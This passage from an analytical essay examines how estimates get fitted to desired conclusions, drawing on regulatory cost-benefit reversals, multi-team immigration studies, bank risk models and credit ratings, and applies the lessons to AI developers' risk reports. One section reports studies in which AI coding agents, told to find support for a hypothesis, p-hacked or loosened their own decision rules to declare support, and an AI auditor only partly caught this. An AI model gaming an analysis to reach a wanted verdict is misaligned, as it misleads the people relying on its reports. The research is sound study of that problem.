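| Change between 2016 and 2018 | Approximate effect on the net value of the stricter standards |
|---|---|
| Size of the car fleet | −$88 billion |
| Climate damage counted only inside the United States | −$24 billion |
| Everything else, mostly technology costs | −$152 billion |
| **Total** | **−$264 billion** |

The first row comes from the agencies' prediction that the freeze would make new cars cheaper yet shrink the total fleet by six million vehicles in 2029. Under economic theory, the fleet should grow, because people buy more of a thing when its price falls. The agencies had added a new model of when owners scrap old cars to an existing model, without letting used-car prices respond to new-car prices. Fewer cars meant 2.4% less driving and therefore fewer crashes, a benefit the agencies valued at $90.7 billion. Bento and colleagues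 calculate that this benefit falls to nearly zero if the fleet stays the same size.

Estimated technology costs rose for a mixture of reasons. The agencies now expected higher car sales and cheaper petrol, which Bento and colleagues accept as plausible. They added components to the cost of electrified cars on the recommendation of the National Academies, which advise the government on science. The law stopped NHTSA from counting some of the ways carmakers can shift compliance credits between fleets and years, though this restriction had not applied to the 2016 analyses. But the agencies dropped some cheaper engine technologies they had included in 2016, and so predicted that 24% of vehicles would have to be strong hybrids by 2025, up from 2.6%. They also started the freeze a year earlier, which added a year of compliance to the comparison and accounts for about 12% of the difference in costs.

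It is tempting to ask which of these changes flipped the result, but the arithmetic doesn't single one out. Starting from the 2016 surplus of $88 billion, the technology costs alone would have produced a deficit of about $64 billion. The fleet change alone would have wiped out the surplus almost exactly, and together with the carbon change it would have produced a deficit of about $24 billion. Only the carbon change was too small to matter by itself. (These sums treat the effects as additive, which is only roughly right.)

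A reviewer who starts from the 2018 deficit and restores the old fleet, the old carbon value or the old technology costs, one at a time, gets a deficit every time, and might then report that the conclusion is robust to each disputed assumption. Testing one input at a time, the usual form of sensitivity analysis, fails when an author has changed more than was needed to produce the result. Bento and colleagues corrected the fleet and the carbon value together, which left a deficit of $64 billion. They then looked for the switching value of the technology costs, the level at which the deficit would disappear. A 26% cut was enough, and would still have left those costs at twice their 2016 level.

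A doubling of technology costs would be stronger evidence of a fitted estimate if agencies that wanted the same policy usually agreed on costs. In 2016 the EPA and NHTSA worked for the same president and supported the same policy, yet the EPA's cost estimate was less than half of NHTSA's. They differed partly because the EPA assumed California and other states would keep their own mandates for zero-emission cars, and NHTSA did not. The six million missing cars are harder to excuse, because the error contradicts basic economics and favours the proposal. But the agencies made it while trying to model effects that the 2016 analysis had ignored, so it may have been an honest mistake.

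Bento was less charitable in the Los Angeles Times' *Trump fuel economy rollback is based on misleading and shoddy calculations* (2018), accusing the agencies of inflating costs and cutting benefits "in an almost embarrassing, dishonest way". The EPA did not respond to the newspaper, and NHTSA said it could not comment on a study it had not read. The published critique is more careful than the interview, and argues that both the 2016 analysis and the rollback analysis probably overstated the cost of compliance.

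### Wetlands worth nothing

The clean-water case is simpler. In 2015 the EPA and the Army Corps of Engineers extended the Clean Water Act to more waterways, largely by including wetlands. Trump ordered a review in February 2017, and in June the agencies proposed rescinding the rule. According to Environmental Health News' *Deciphering dueling analyses of clean water regulations*, the agencies' two cost-benefit analyses used largely the same data. The earlier analysis valued the benefits of protecting wetlands at more than $500 million, but in 2017 the agencies decided they could not quantify those benefits and in effect counted them as zero. Quantified benefits fell by almost 90%, according to Lab Manager's *Decision to Rescind Waters of the United States Rule*, which draws on a comparison in *Science* by the economists Kevin Boyle, Matthew Kotchen and Kerry Smith.

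The agencies' reason was that the studies behind the wetland values were old. Resources for the Future, a research institute, finds this unconvincing. Valuation methods have not changed much since 2000, and public support for protecting ecosystems has held steady or grown, so newer studies would, if anything, give higher values. Boyle, Kotchen and Smith also found ten more recent studies that the agencies could have examined.

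A better argument would have been that many valuation studies concern large water bodies, coasts or famous wetlands such as the Everglades, and their results may not carry over to the small upstream waters that the rule would have covered. Clean water is also hard to value in general. Keiser, Kling and Shapiro (2018) reviewed about 20 evaluations of American water policies and found a median benefit of 37 cents for each dollar of cost. They could not tell whether the policies were really that poor or the studies had missed much of the benefit.

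Doubt about a value is a reason to widen its range. An author who replaces the value with zero has chosen the end of the range that most favours one side. The same thing happens when an author leaves a route to harm out of a risk estimate because nobody can say how likely it is. Even if the omission is honest and clearly marked, the total treats the unknown risk as zero.

In 2020 the Trump administration issued a replacement, the Navigable Waters Protection Rule. Its analysis relied on another convenient assumption, that many states would regulate the waters themselves once the federal government withdrew, so narrowing the federal rule would lose little. Boyle told Virginia Tech (2021) that no research supported this, and that many of the states the EPA had counted on would probably not act. When an administration reaches the same conclusion twice from different doubtful assumptions, a reviewer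 has more reason for suspicion than either assumption would give alone. The officials may still have sincerely thought the earlier rule was bad and used whatever argument was available, which would be motivated reasoning rather than deliberate slanting of the analysis.

### New evidence and new choices

A government may have good reasons to change an estimate, so a reviewer needs to separate what the authors learned between the two analyses from what they decided. Lower petrol prices are new evidence, and the Obama administration would presumably have had to use them too. A statute that forbids an agency to count credits is a legal constraint rather than evidence or a free choice. The change in the value of wetlands was a decision, because nothing that happened to them between 2015 and 2017 reduced their value to zero.

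The *social cost of carbon*, the estimated harm in dollars from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide, shows how much a choice alone can change an estimate. It fell from $48 to $7 a ton between the two fuel-economy analyses because the agencies stopped counting harm outside the United States. That cut the climate benefits of the standards from $27.8 billion to $4.3 billion without any new finding about the climate. Bento and colleagues side with economists who think the global figure is right, but someone who believes a government should weigh only its own citizens' losses could disagree without making a scientific error.

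A change like this is easy to undo. Anyone who prefers the global figure can multiply the climate benefits by about seven and check whether the conclusion still holds. Readers can also undo an AI developer's choice between absolute and marginal risk if the report gives both. The fleet-size error is harder to undo because it is inside a model and affects the estimates of driving, fuel use and crashes at once.

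In *Destabilizing Environmental Regulation*, Revesz describes a broader pattern in how the first Trump administration treated clean air and water rules. Revesz writes that the administration concentrated on costs while ignoring benefits, set aside public health research, revived discredited scientific models and stopped counting indirect benefits. Clean air rules are an obvious target because they provide the overwhelming majority of the benefits that federal agencies express in money. Revesz openly criticizes the policy, and a list of one administration's moves can't show how often its opponents make similar ones in the other direction.

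All evidence from reversed rules has this problem. Critics tend to examine the second analysis because it looks like the reversal, but the first administration had a preference too. The staff, the law and the economy also change with the president. Keeping the data fixed helps separate the effect of preference from these other changes.

### Seventy-one teams and one dataset

The sociologist Nate Breznau and colleagues gave 71 teams (158 researchers) the same survey data and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Before the analysis, they asked each researcher whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The teams produced 1,253 estimates, ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive. The original study found that the researchers' characteristics did not explain the differences.

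Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalysed the results and disagreed. On a scale where negative numbers mean that immigration reduces support, the average estimate was 0.014 for teams in favour of immigration, −0.008 for moderate teams and −0.019 for teams against it. These averages differ little, but 11.9% of the anti-immigration teams' estimates were negative and statistically significant, compared with 2.8% of the pro-immigration teams'. After adjusting for team size, experience and academic discipline, Borjas and Breznau found a gap of 0.085 between pro- and anti-immigration teams, comparable to moving from the 16th percentile of all the estimates to the 63rd.

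Combinations of five decisions accounted for about two-thirds of this gap. Teams chose whether to merge several survey questions into one score, model variation between countries and years separately, use every available country, and include the 2016 survey. They also chose whether to measure immigration as the share of people born abroad or as yearly arrivals. No single decision mattered much, but only anti-immigration teams used the combinations that gave the lowest results, and only pro-immigration teams used those that gave the highest.

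If the pattern is real, this also explains why the original study missed it. Its statistical model compared teams after adjusting for the methods they had used. If a preference affects the results through the choice of method, that adjustment removes the effect the study was trying to detect. Someone who concludes that two risk estimates agree "once differences in method are taken into account" makes the same mistake.

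Other participants had graded each team's design without seeing its results. Moderate teams averaged 0.35 on a standardised scale, anti-immigration teams 0.03 and pro-immigration teams −0.33. So experts could to some extent recognise weaker designs from a description alone. An unusual design might still be better, as Borjas and Breznau concede, even though graders who reward the conventional approach will mark it down.

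Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced Borjas and Breznau's numbers but argued that the finding depended on how the teams had been sorted into disciplines. Four teams were each alone in their category. With no other team for comparison, they contributed nothing to the estimated effect, so 80 estimates that went against the hypothesis dropped out. When Auspurg and Brüderl restored these estimates, the effect was no longer statistically significant. In their reply, *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau called the claim of a coding error "simply false" and stood by their conclusions.

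Both sides had run something like a multiverse analysis. Borjas and Breznau tried 883 versions of their model and found an effect in 88% of them, using a lenient test of significance. Their critics tried 84, and according to the commentary *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, only the original authors' preferred version and two similar ones showed a significant association. The two sides used the same data but got 88% and 4% because they disagreed about which versions were reasonable. A multiverse analysis reduces an author's freedom to pick one favourable result, but somebody still has to decide which combinations are defensible, and that person can also prefer a particular result.

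The critics are more convincing about the size of the effect. The raw differences are small, only nine teams opposed immigration, and the study did not assign researchers their opinions. Borjas and Breznau themselves call the evidence exploratory. It still supports a narrower, useful conclusion. Experts can get positive or negative estimates from the same data through choices that each look acceptable, and a reviewer cannot detect this from any single choice.

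### Checking the results that look wrong

An analyst can get a biased answer without choosing a biased method, by checking inconvenient results for mistakes more carefully than convenient ones. Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases*, tested for this among people applying for research jobs at the World Bank. About a thousand applicants analysed data from an invented trial of a teaching programme. They first read the results of six real trials of similar programmes, all positive, and most then predicted a positive effect of about the same size.

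The data file recorded missing pupil test scores as 99, as the accompanying notes explained. Applicants who treated 99 as a real score found a large effect, when the true effect was about zero. Ferman and Finamor randomly gave half the applicants data in which this mistake made the programme appear to work, as they expected, and the other half data in which it made the programme appear to do harm. Each applicant then analysed a second set of data in which the mistake gave the opposite result.

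Among applicants who could run a basic regression, 7.8% noticed the problem when the false result matched their expectations. Ferman and Finamor estimate that a surprising result raised this by 1.4 percentage points, or almost a fifth. The evidence is thin. Their preregistered comparison, which used only the first set of data, gave a difference of 1.0 point that could easily be chance. The 1.4-point estimate is more precise, but it also uses a second set of data that they decided to include later, and it is right at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

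More than nine in ten applicants missed the error, even though they had a good reason to be accurate because their answers counted towards a job. Skill helped them find it but did not visibly reduce the asymmetry. The estimated asymmetry was larger among the better programmers, though mostly not by enough to rule out chance.

The size of this bias depends on how many errors people catch. If mistakes are equally likely to push a result in either direction, and analysts catch 7.8% of those that give expected results and 9.2% of those that give surprising ones, then 50.4% of the mistakes they miss will favour the expected answer, which is hardly a bias. A more careful team that is also a fifth better at catching mistakes behind surprising results might catch 80% and 96%. It would miss far fewer mistakes, but five out of six of those would favour the expected answer. A company's assurance that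 many people checked its risk estimate is therefore less comforting than it sounds unless they checked the reassuring results as hard as the alarming ones.

This experiment concerns expectations, since the applicants had no reason to care whether an imaginary teaching programme worked. Two older experiments, which Borjas and Breznau describe, come closer to testing preferences. In one, psychologists reviewed a paper about students who had occupied a campus building. The versions differed only in whether they concluded that the activists were psychologically better or worse off than other students. Left-leaning reviewers ranked the paper higher when it favoured the activists. In the other, Norwegian researchers assessed an invented study of relations between majorities and minorities, and rated its design more highly when the conclusion suited left-liberal views. Reviewers who want to find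 a risk estimate too low, or sound, can also let the conclusion affect their judgement of the methods, so outside reviewers need to be checked for bias as well as authors.

### Analysts who follow instructions

Few researchers have varied the result an analyst wants and then observed the complete analysis, partly because organising dozens of human teams takes months. AI agents can run many such analyses cheaply, and an experimenter can assign each agent a preferred result. The findings also matter for what they show about AI agents themselves, because companies are giving more analysis to their models.

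*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports 4,946 analyses run with four language models and three datasets. The questions were whether football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players, whether AI assistance makes programming tasks take longer, and whether people who watch more television news have policy views that fit their ideology more closely. Some agents received neutral instructions, while others were told that the hypothesis was plausible or that it was implausible. Another group was told to look for analyses that supported the hypothesis, and the last group was explicitly encouraged to *p-hack*, which means trying analyses until one gives the wanted result.

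Telling agents that the hypothesis was plausible changed their conclusions only modestly, but ordering them to find support had a large effect. Compared with the most sceptical instructions, those that pushed hardest for support raised the share of agents declaring the hypothesis supported by 34 percentage points for television news and 66 for programming.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, found a similar contrast using the immigration data from the human study. They ran Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 20 times each under several sets of instructions. When they told the agents to act as a social scientist who believed that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies, the average estimates hardly changed. When they told the agents to select the results closest to the hypothesis, the number of Claude Code runs that supported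 it rose from 2 to 18, while the number of Codex runs rose only from 3 to 5.

Claude Code's estimates changed much less than its verdicts. The share that was significantly negative rose from 19% to 26%, which could be chance. The agent mostly changed how it drew a conclusion from mixed estimates. Under neutral instructions, 11 of its 20 plans contained an explicit rule for this, such as declaring support only if at least four of six results were negative and significant, compared with only 8 under the instruction to find support. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the shift in verdicts mainly to these missing rules.

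Their counts suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Under neutral instructions, none of the 11 runs with an explicit rule ended in support, the wanted verdict. Under biased instructions, at least six of the eight did, some by choosing a looser rule or stretching the one they had. In one, the agent wrote that the conclusion depended on which summary it used, then picked the summary that gave support. A limit written down in advance protects a risk estimate only if the author can't also decide how to measure the evidence against it.

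In the original immigration study, the share of a team's results that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' written conclusions. AI risk reports that end in a label are vulnerable to bias at the same step, when their writers turn results into a conclusion.

These agents responded to orders but not to a belief alone, which is weak evidence that people would do the same. A sentence in a prompt doesn't give a model a stake in the outcome. An employee who expects a release to succeed may also own shares in the company, have colleagues who depend on the release, and have spent a year working on it. That employee may also infer an instruction that nobody gave.

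Bertran and colleagues also measured how well an auditor could catch the biased runs. The auditor, itself a language model, read the full record of each analysis, including code and intermediate results. It rejected 23% of the neutral runs and 57% of those with encouragement to p-hack. A rejection therefore multiplied the odds that the analyst had been encouraged to p-hack by about 2.5, and a pass cut those odds by a little under half. Among the runs that passed, eager instructions still produced more support than sceptical ones.

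The models behind this average differed widely. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rejection rate rose from 5% to 48%, a likelihood ratio of nearly 10. For the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, it rose from 29% to 32%, so a rejection was almost no evidence of motive. Haiku's neutral runs failed so often for other reasons that the auditor could barely distinguish the biased ones. Likewise, a methodological flaw in a risk report is better evidence of fitting if the author's other work is usually careful.

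### One report and no rival

In the reversed rules, most of the change in officials' estimates came from their choices about what to include and what would otherwise happen. They left out wetlands and foreign climate damage, ruled out cheaper engines, and assumed that states would replace federal protection. The immigration teams differed over which countries, years and definitions to use. Fewer of the large changes came from adjusting a measured quantity. One exception is the rebound effect, which officials doubled even though recent research pointed to a smaller one. This suggests starting a review of an AI risk report with the harms the developer left out, the safeguards it assumes will work, and the alternative it uses to measure marginal risk.

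The pattern may partly reflect what critics can see, since an omitted category is easier to notice than ten inputs that are each 20% too low. Economists also write about the reversals that look worst, so these cases don't show how often new governments fit their estimates to decisions they have already made.

A reviewer who sees only one estimate has nothing to compare it with. Without the 2015 analysis, the 2017 statement that wetland benefits were unquantifiable would have looked like caution. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a related problem in research that relies on language models. If a researcher tries many configurations and reports the one that worked, readers of the paper can't distinguish the result from a genuine discovery. Rerunning that configuration may even reproduce the result, because the researcher chose it for the result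 it gave.

The immigration study gives a rough idea of how little one estimate reveals about a team's views, even if Borjas and Breznau are right. Significantly negative results were about four times as common among the anti-immigration teams' estimates as among the pro-immigration teams'. Nine teams were anti-immigration and 31 were pro-immigration, so a team picked at random from these 40 would have a 22% chance of being anti-immigration. One significantly negative estimate would raise that chance to about 55%, while any other result would lower it only to about 21%.

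Few people outside a frontier AI company have access to its models, safeguards and incident records, so there is seldom a rival report to compare with the company's own. A rival report with a higher risk estimate would not prove that the company fitted its estimate to the deployment decision, because the rival's author might have wanted a higher estimate, and both estimates could be wrong.

AI analysts could supply some of the missing comparisons. Bertran and colleagues gave AI analysts the method that one human team had documented in an earlier study of football referees, and let them fill in whatever the team had left unstated. The analysts' estimates clustered around the team's own, so the team's undocumented choices had not driven the result. A reviewer could do the same with a risk report if its data were available. But the AI analysts would start from the author's documented method,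 so if the author fitted the estimate by choosing that method, they would reproduce the fitted figure.

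## Statistical traces in large sets of estimates

A preference too weak to detect in one estimate can show up across hundreds of them. If analysts adjust only the figures that fall just short of a limit, each report may look reasonable, but the collection will show values bunched just on the acceptable side. Researchers have looked for such patterns in medicine pricing, bank regulation and credit ratings, where many people estimate the same kind of quantity and have a financial stake in the answer. They count the values on either side of a limit, compare estimators whose incentives differ, or compare published figures with the output of the estimator's own model.

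### Counting values on either side of a limit

Economists judge a medicine by its *cost-effectiveness ratio*, the extra cost of using it divided by the extra health it brings. They usually measure health in *quality-adjusted life years* (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health. A common limit for good value is $50,000 per QALY, so a manufacturer that pays for a study would like the ratio to fall below that.

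To test for bunching, a reviewer chooses the limit and a narrow band around it before looking at the results, say from $45,000 to $55,000. The reviewer then counts the ratios on each side of the limit within the band and calculates how often chance alone would put at least that many below the limit. If 29 of 40 ratios are below the limit, and each was equally likely to fall on either side, the chance of 29 or more is about 0.003. Five out of five ratios below the limit would be weaker evidence, since the chance of that is (½)⁵, or about 0.03.

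Equal likelihood may be the wrong baseline, though. Suppose 40 AI systems start with honest risk estimates close to a limit, 20 on each side. The developers of nine failing systems then add safeguards that reduce the risk enough for those systems to pass. Now 29 of the 40 pass, although no estimate has been fitted. The limit is meant to prompt such improvements. Similarly, a drug company can cut its price until the medicine becomes good value. If honest improvement puts 70% of near-limit cases on the favourable side, 29 or more out of 40 will fall there 44% of the time, and five out of five will 17% of the time.

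A reviewer can improve the baseline by repeating the count around a value that nobody cares about, such as $40,000, or by counting estimates from authors with no stake in the result. Neither step can distinguish improvement from fitting, so the reviewer also needs to know what changed between the failing estimate and the passing one. A new safeguard that holds up in fresh tests is a good reason for a lower estimate, but a new assumption about how many attackers will try needs closer scrutiny.

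The evidence on medicines mostly comes from a coarser comparison, the share of studies below the limit. *Facilitating bias in cost-effectiveness analysis*, a critique of such studies, reports an analysis of 8,192 studies that Xie and Zhou published in the *BMJ* in 2022. Industry had funded 30% of the studies. Of those, 78.7% put the ratio below $50,000, compared with 65.4% of the rest. The difference is clear across thousands of studies, but it gives almost no information about any one of them. A ratio below the limit is only 1.2 times as probable in an industry-funded study as in the others, so finding one raises the probability of industry funding from 30% to 34%.

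These shares can't show whether authors were trying to get under the limit. *Perspective and Costing in Cost-Effectiveness Analysis, 1974–2018* drew on 19,946 ratios. Among those that counted only costs to the health system, it found a median of $18,000 per QALY in studies sponsored by drug and device companies and $31,000 in others. Both medians are far below the $50,000 limit, so shading only the ratios just above it would barely have changed them. Whatever separates the two groups therefore also affects ratios far from the limit, where a bunching test would miss it.

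Sponsored studies may favor the sponsor's product because companies pay for studies of products they expect to do well, or because they decline to publish disappointing results. Comparing studies of similar drugs weakens the first explanation. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* reviewed studies of one class of cholesterol-lowering drugs. Every company-sponsored study concluded that the sponsor's statin was good value against the alternative, which was sometimes a competitor's statin. In a review of drugs for advanced breast cancer, *Reviewing the quality, health benefit and value for money of chemotherapy*, 14 of 25 industry-sponsored results showed a benefit worth more than its cost, compared with one of the 23 others. If the results were independent, a gap that wide would arise by chance about once in 10,000 times, but results from the same study are not independent.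 The reviewers also scored the quality of the studies and found no apparent link between quality and sponsorship, so a quality checklist alone would not have revealed the difference.

### The same borrower, rated by different banks

Banks have to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called *capital*, to absorb losses. Under the international rules known as Basel II, a large bank can use its own estimate of the chance that a borrower will default within a year to calculate how much capital the loan requires. Capital is expensive, and a lower estimate means the bank needs less of it. The bank is therefore in much the same position as an AI developer that writes its own risk report.

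When several banks share one loan, they all have to estimate the same borrower's chance of default. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014, a draft of an article published in 2018) compares such estimates using reports that 15 large banks made to American supervisors on thousands of shared loans between 2010 and 2013. For each loan, it measures how far each bank's estimate was from the median. One bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median, and another's averaged 69% above.

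Plosser and Santos then compared these gaps with how much each bank stood to gain. A bank with little capital is closer to the regulatory minimum, so it benefits more from a low estimate. Banks' default estimates were about 0.07 percentage points lower, a tenth of the typical 0.7%, for each percentage point less capital they held relative to their risk-weighted assets. The difference in estimates between low-capital and high-capital banks could reach one percentage point, enough to change the capital required for a typical loan by a third.

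Plosser and Santos followed each bank over time and found that its risk estimates tended to be lower, relative to other banks', when its own capital was lower. A stable attitude to risk would not produce this pattern, though it could lead a bank to hold little capital and honestly report low estimates. Poor modelling would not produce it either, because it should make estimates scattered instead of low. The pattern was at least as strong among banks that had arranged the loan themselves, which have other reasons to take part. This suggests that it doesn't arise just because banks choose to join loans they feel optimistic about. The pattern was weaker for borrowers listed on the stock exchange, whose public accounts and ratings leave a bank less room for judgement.

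The sign of fitting is that disagreement between estimates follows the incentive. Disagreement alone would have been poor evidence. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, found that nine large American banks gave substantially different risk estimates for the same loans, but that only a few were systematically high or low. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, in *Banking on Disagreement*, found more disagreement on larger loans and in larger lending groups, and higher interest rates where lenders disagreed more, as one would expect if the borrower's risk was hard to judge.

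The comparison is also limited to differences between banks. Its benchmark is the median of banks that all prefer low estimates, so Plosser and Santos would have found nothing if every bank had lowered its estimates by the same amount. Only later defaults can show whether all the banks report too little risk.

### Reported risk against defaults

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses data on actual loan defaults. Germany introduced the new capital rules in 2007, and 45 of the 1,603 banks in the data adopted the internal-models approach. Supervisors had to approve each model before a bank could use it, so for several years the capital requirement depended on the bank's own estimate for only some of its loans. These banks reported default estimates for both groups of loans.

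| Loans by the 45 banks, 2008–2012 | Estimate determined capital | Estimate did not determine capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, range over the five years | 2.1–3.0% | 1.9–2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The estimates that determined the banks' capital requirements, where a lower figure saved them money, were too low in all five years, during both the recession and the recovery. The estimates that did not affect capital were about right in the first year and slightly too high afterwards. An unexpectedly weak economy should have affected both groups. The two groups contained different borrowers, so Behn and colleagues also looked at firms that had one loan of each kind in the same year. Banks put the same firm's chance of default 22–29% lower when the estimate determined capital.

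The shortfall was greatest among the borrowers that banks rated safest. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, the average estimate was 0.06% and the actual default rate was 0.53%, almost nine times as high. Some of this gap would occur even with honest estimates, because the lowest estimates are more likely to be too low by chance. But banks with less capital also reported lower estimates for the same firm, and the underestimation disappeared among loans from the best-capitalised banks. Behn and colleagues calculate that the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital, an increase of 76% on the unsecured part of these loans, if actual default rates had replaced their estimates.

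Both research teams also tested whether shading was heaviest where it saved the most capital, and they got opposite answers. The capital formula is steep for safe borrowers and flatter for risky ones. Behn and colleagues reasoned that a small cut in the estimate saves most on a safe borrower, and they found the worst underestimates among safe borrowers. Plosser and Santos reasoned that a bank needs a larger cut to save the same amount on a risky borrower, and they found more shading among risky borrowers. The two studies used different countries and benchmarks, so both findings may be right. But if an incentive can explain either result, neither result is strong evidence for that incentive unless the researcher committed to a prediction beforehand.

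The low estimates came mainly from new loans. When an existing loan moved to the new rules, the bank's estimate for the borrower did not change significantly, perhaps because a supervisor would have noticed a sudden drop. Banks underestimated defaults on loans made in the year after the reform by about 0.8 percentage points more in 2009, and one point more in 2010, than on loans made in the year before it. A new AI system is like a new loan in that there is no earlier risk estimate to compare with the current one.

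Behn and colleagues say that their paper is not about outright fraud. Banks may have stopped recording unfavourable impressions of customers when no model required them, or competed harder for customers whose risk their models happened to underestimate. The second is a selection effect, because the bank with the lowest risk estimate tends to win the loan.

### What a price can reveal

The interest rates help distinguish between these explanations. Suppose a bank believes that a borrower has a 2% chance of defaulting this year and that it would lose half the loan in a default. It needs to add about one percentage point to the interest rate to cover the expected loss. If it reports a 1% chance to the supervisor but still charges the full point, the interest rate fits a belief of 2% better than a belief of 1%. The bank has good reason to set the rate according to what it believes, because it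 loses money if it charges too little for risk and loses the customer if it charges too much. It doesn't lose money by reporting too low a risk unless the supervisor objects.

The German banks charged higher interest rates on the loans in the low-estimate group, even to the same firm in the same year. If they had believed these loans were safer, they should have charged less, especially since the loans needed less capital and so were cheaper to provide. Behn and colleagues conclude that the banks knew about the extra risk. The supervisors could not have made this comparison because they did not see the interest rates.

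Prices are still imperfect evidence of what a bank believes. A bank may charge more because the borrower has nowhere else to go. Behn and colleagues also had to reconstruct the rates from repayments and company accounts, which they could do for only a small part of their sample. The people who set a bank's prices may also know things that its risk modellers don't, in which case nobody deliberately left that information out of the estimate.

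Plosser and Santos found a similar mismatch among the eight banks for which they had enough pricing data. Banks with less capital charged more for each unit of risk they reported, as they would if the reported risk was too low. Their default estimates also explained less of the variation in their own interest rates. If a bank was only more optimistic than its rivals, its interest rates should have been low too and moved with its estimates. AI developers don't charge for catastrophic risk, but a reviewer can look at other conduct that would hurt the developer if the published estimate were wrong.

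### Losses beyond the reported risk

Banks also trade securities, and for this they report a *value at risk*, typically the loss they expect to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so if the estimate is accurate, a bank's losses should exceed it 0.63 times a quarter on average. Such losses are frequent enough that outsiders can check the estimate within months.

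*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) uses 497 quarterly reports from 16 large banks for 2002–2013. A bank's losses exceeded its reported risk estimates an average of 0.54 times a quarter, which looks like excellent calibration. But the rate was 0.09 in the years before the financial crisis, 1.52 in 2007–2009 and 0.15 afterwards. A reviewer who checked only the overall average would have approved models that failed during the crisis, when they were most needed.

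The crisis surprised everyone, so Begley and colleagues compared each bank with its own average and with other banks in the same quarter. When a bank started a quarter with capital one standard deviation lower, its losses exceeded its reported value at risk 1.17 more times that quarter. Taking bigger gambles when short of capital would not produce this pattern if the bank reported honestly, because it would report a higher value at risk and its losses would still exceed that value one day in a hundred. On some simplifying assumptions, Begley and colleagues estimate that a bank with capital one standard deviation lower understated its risk by about 20%.

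The banks that lost capital in the crisis may still have been the ones with bad models. To address this, Begley and colleagues used a threshold in the rules. A bank whose losses exceed its risk estimate up to four times in a year faces no extra scrutiny, but from the fifth breach it has to justify its model and usually hold more capital. A bank with two or three breaches in the past three quarters can expect to stay under the limit, so it has a strong reason to be careful. A bank with four to seven can expect to cross the limit anyway, so it has less to lose from another breach. In the next quarter, banks in the first group averaged 0.5 breaches and those in the second averaged 2.48.

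A failing model will probably keep failing, so some gap would appear even without any change in incentives. Begley and colleagues answer that this persistence alone should make model quality worsen gradually with the number of past breaches, not jump at the limit. That is reasonable, but only 24 of their observations were just over the limit, so a jump is hard to tell from a steep slope. The relationship with capital is based on much more data.

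### Ratings that departed from the model

Estimators sometimes run a formal model and then override its result. If a reviewer can get both figures, the difference between them is the part of the estimate that came from judgement.

Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, did this for *collateralised debt obligations* (CDOs), which are pools of loans or bonds that a bank divides into slices and sells. Investors in the safest slice get paid first, and that slice is usually rated AAA, the top rating. A pool is worth more when the rating agency rates more of it AAA. The issuing bank chooses which agencies to hire and can go to another if it dislikes the rating. Issuers could also use the agencies' software, so they often knew the model's output in advance.

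Griffin and Tang had one large agency's data on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. According to their 2009 draft, in 84% of cases the agency rated more of the pool AAA than its model supported, and the average addition was 12.1% of the pool. The model's output correlated closely with a simple simulation that Griffin and Tang built (0.82) but much less with the share that the agency actually rated AAA (0.49).

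Departing from a model can be good practice, because an analyst may know something the model leaves out, and because correcting for noise means raising the lowest outputs and lowering the highest. The agency raised the lowest outputs but did not lower the highest. In the fifth of CDOs where the model allowed the least AAA, it allowed 42.6% of the pool on average, and the agency added another 26.8% of the pool. In the fifth where the model allowed the most, the agency made almost no adjustment, and 85.3% of the pool was rated AAA.

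Griffin and Tang found that neither insurance, spare collateral nor an experienced manager explained the adjustments. Agencies later downgraded the CDOs that had received large adjustments more severely than others, though these CDOs should have done no worse if the adjustments had reflected real knowledge. Griffin and Tang reported the same pattern when they published the article in 2012.

Competition for customers is a plausible motive. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* compared the two main agencies and found that each made upward adjustments when its rival used more lenient assumptions. AAA slices rated by both agencies defaulted more often than those rated by only one.

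### Too few AI estimates to test

German supervisors had approved the models that Behn and colleagues criticised, and the rules required annual validation. Behn and colleagues suggest that the supervisors missed the problem partly because they examined each model separately, with too few observations to draw a conclusion. The pattern became obvious only when the researchers pooled almost 240,000 loans. A reviewer of one AI risk report is in a worse position than the supervisors were, because the report may contain only a handful of estimates and none of the outcomes.

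A bunching test can easily miss fitting when there are few estimates. Suppose fitting raises the share of near-limit estimates on the favourable side from 50% to 70%, and a reviewer wants to keep the false-alarm rate below 5%. With 40 estimates, the reviewer could treat 26 or more favourable ones as suspicious. Chance alone would produce that many 4% of the time, and the test would detect the fitting about 81% of the time. With ten estimates, at least nine would have to be favourable, and the test would detect the fitting only 15% of the time. With five, all would have to be favourable, and the detection rate would be 17%. Finding nothing suspicious in five estimates is therefore hardly any reassurance.

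Anthropic rated four risks in its February 2026 report and plans a new report every three to six months. At that rate it would take two and a half to five years to publish 40 ratings. Even then, few of them might be close to a limit, and successive ratings of similar models would share most of their assumptions. Five estimates that all depend on one claim about the models' covert abilities are closer to one observation than to five.

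Verbal ratings make the problem worse because a reviewer cannot tell whether "very low" means just below a limit or far below it, or whether two developers mean the same thing by it. Pooling developers' reports would provide more estimates, but developers define harms and limits differently, so a reviewer could not place their labels on one scale.

The banking studies were possible because regulators had made many banks report the same quantity, in the same unit, over the same period. Similar rules for AI developers would make versions of these tests possible.

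| Test | What AI developers would have to report |
|---|---|
| Bunching | A numerical estimate or range for each system and defined harm, the limit in force at the time, and every earlier estimate with the reason it changed |
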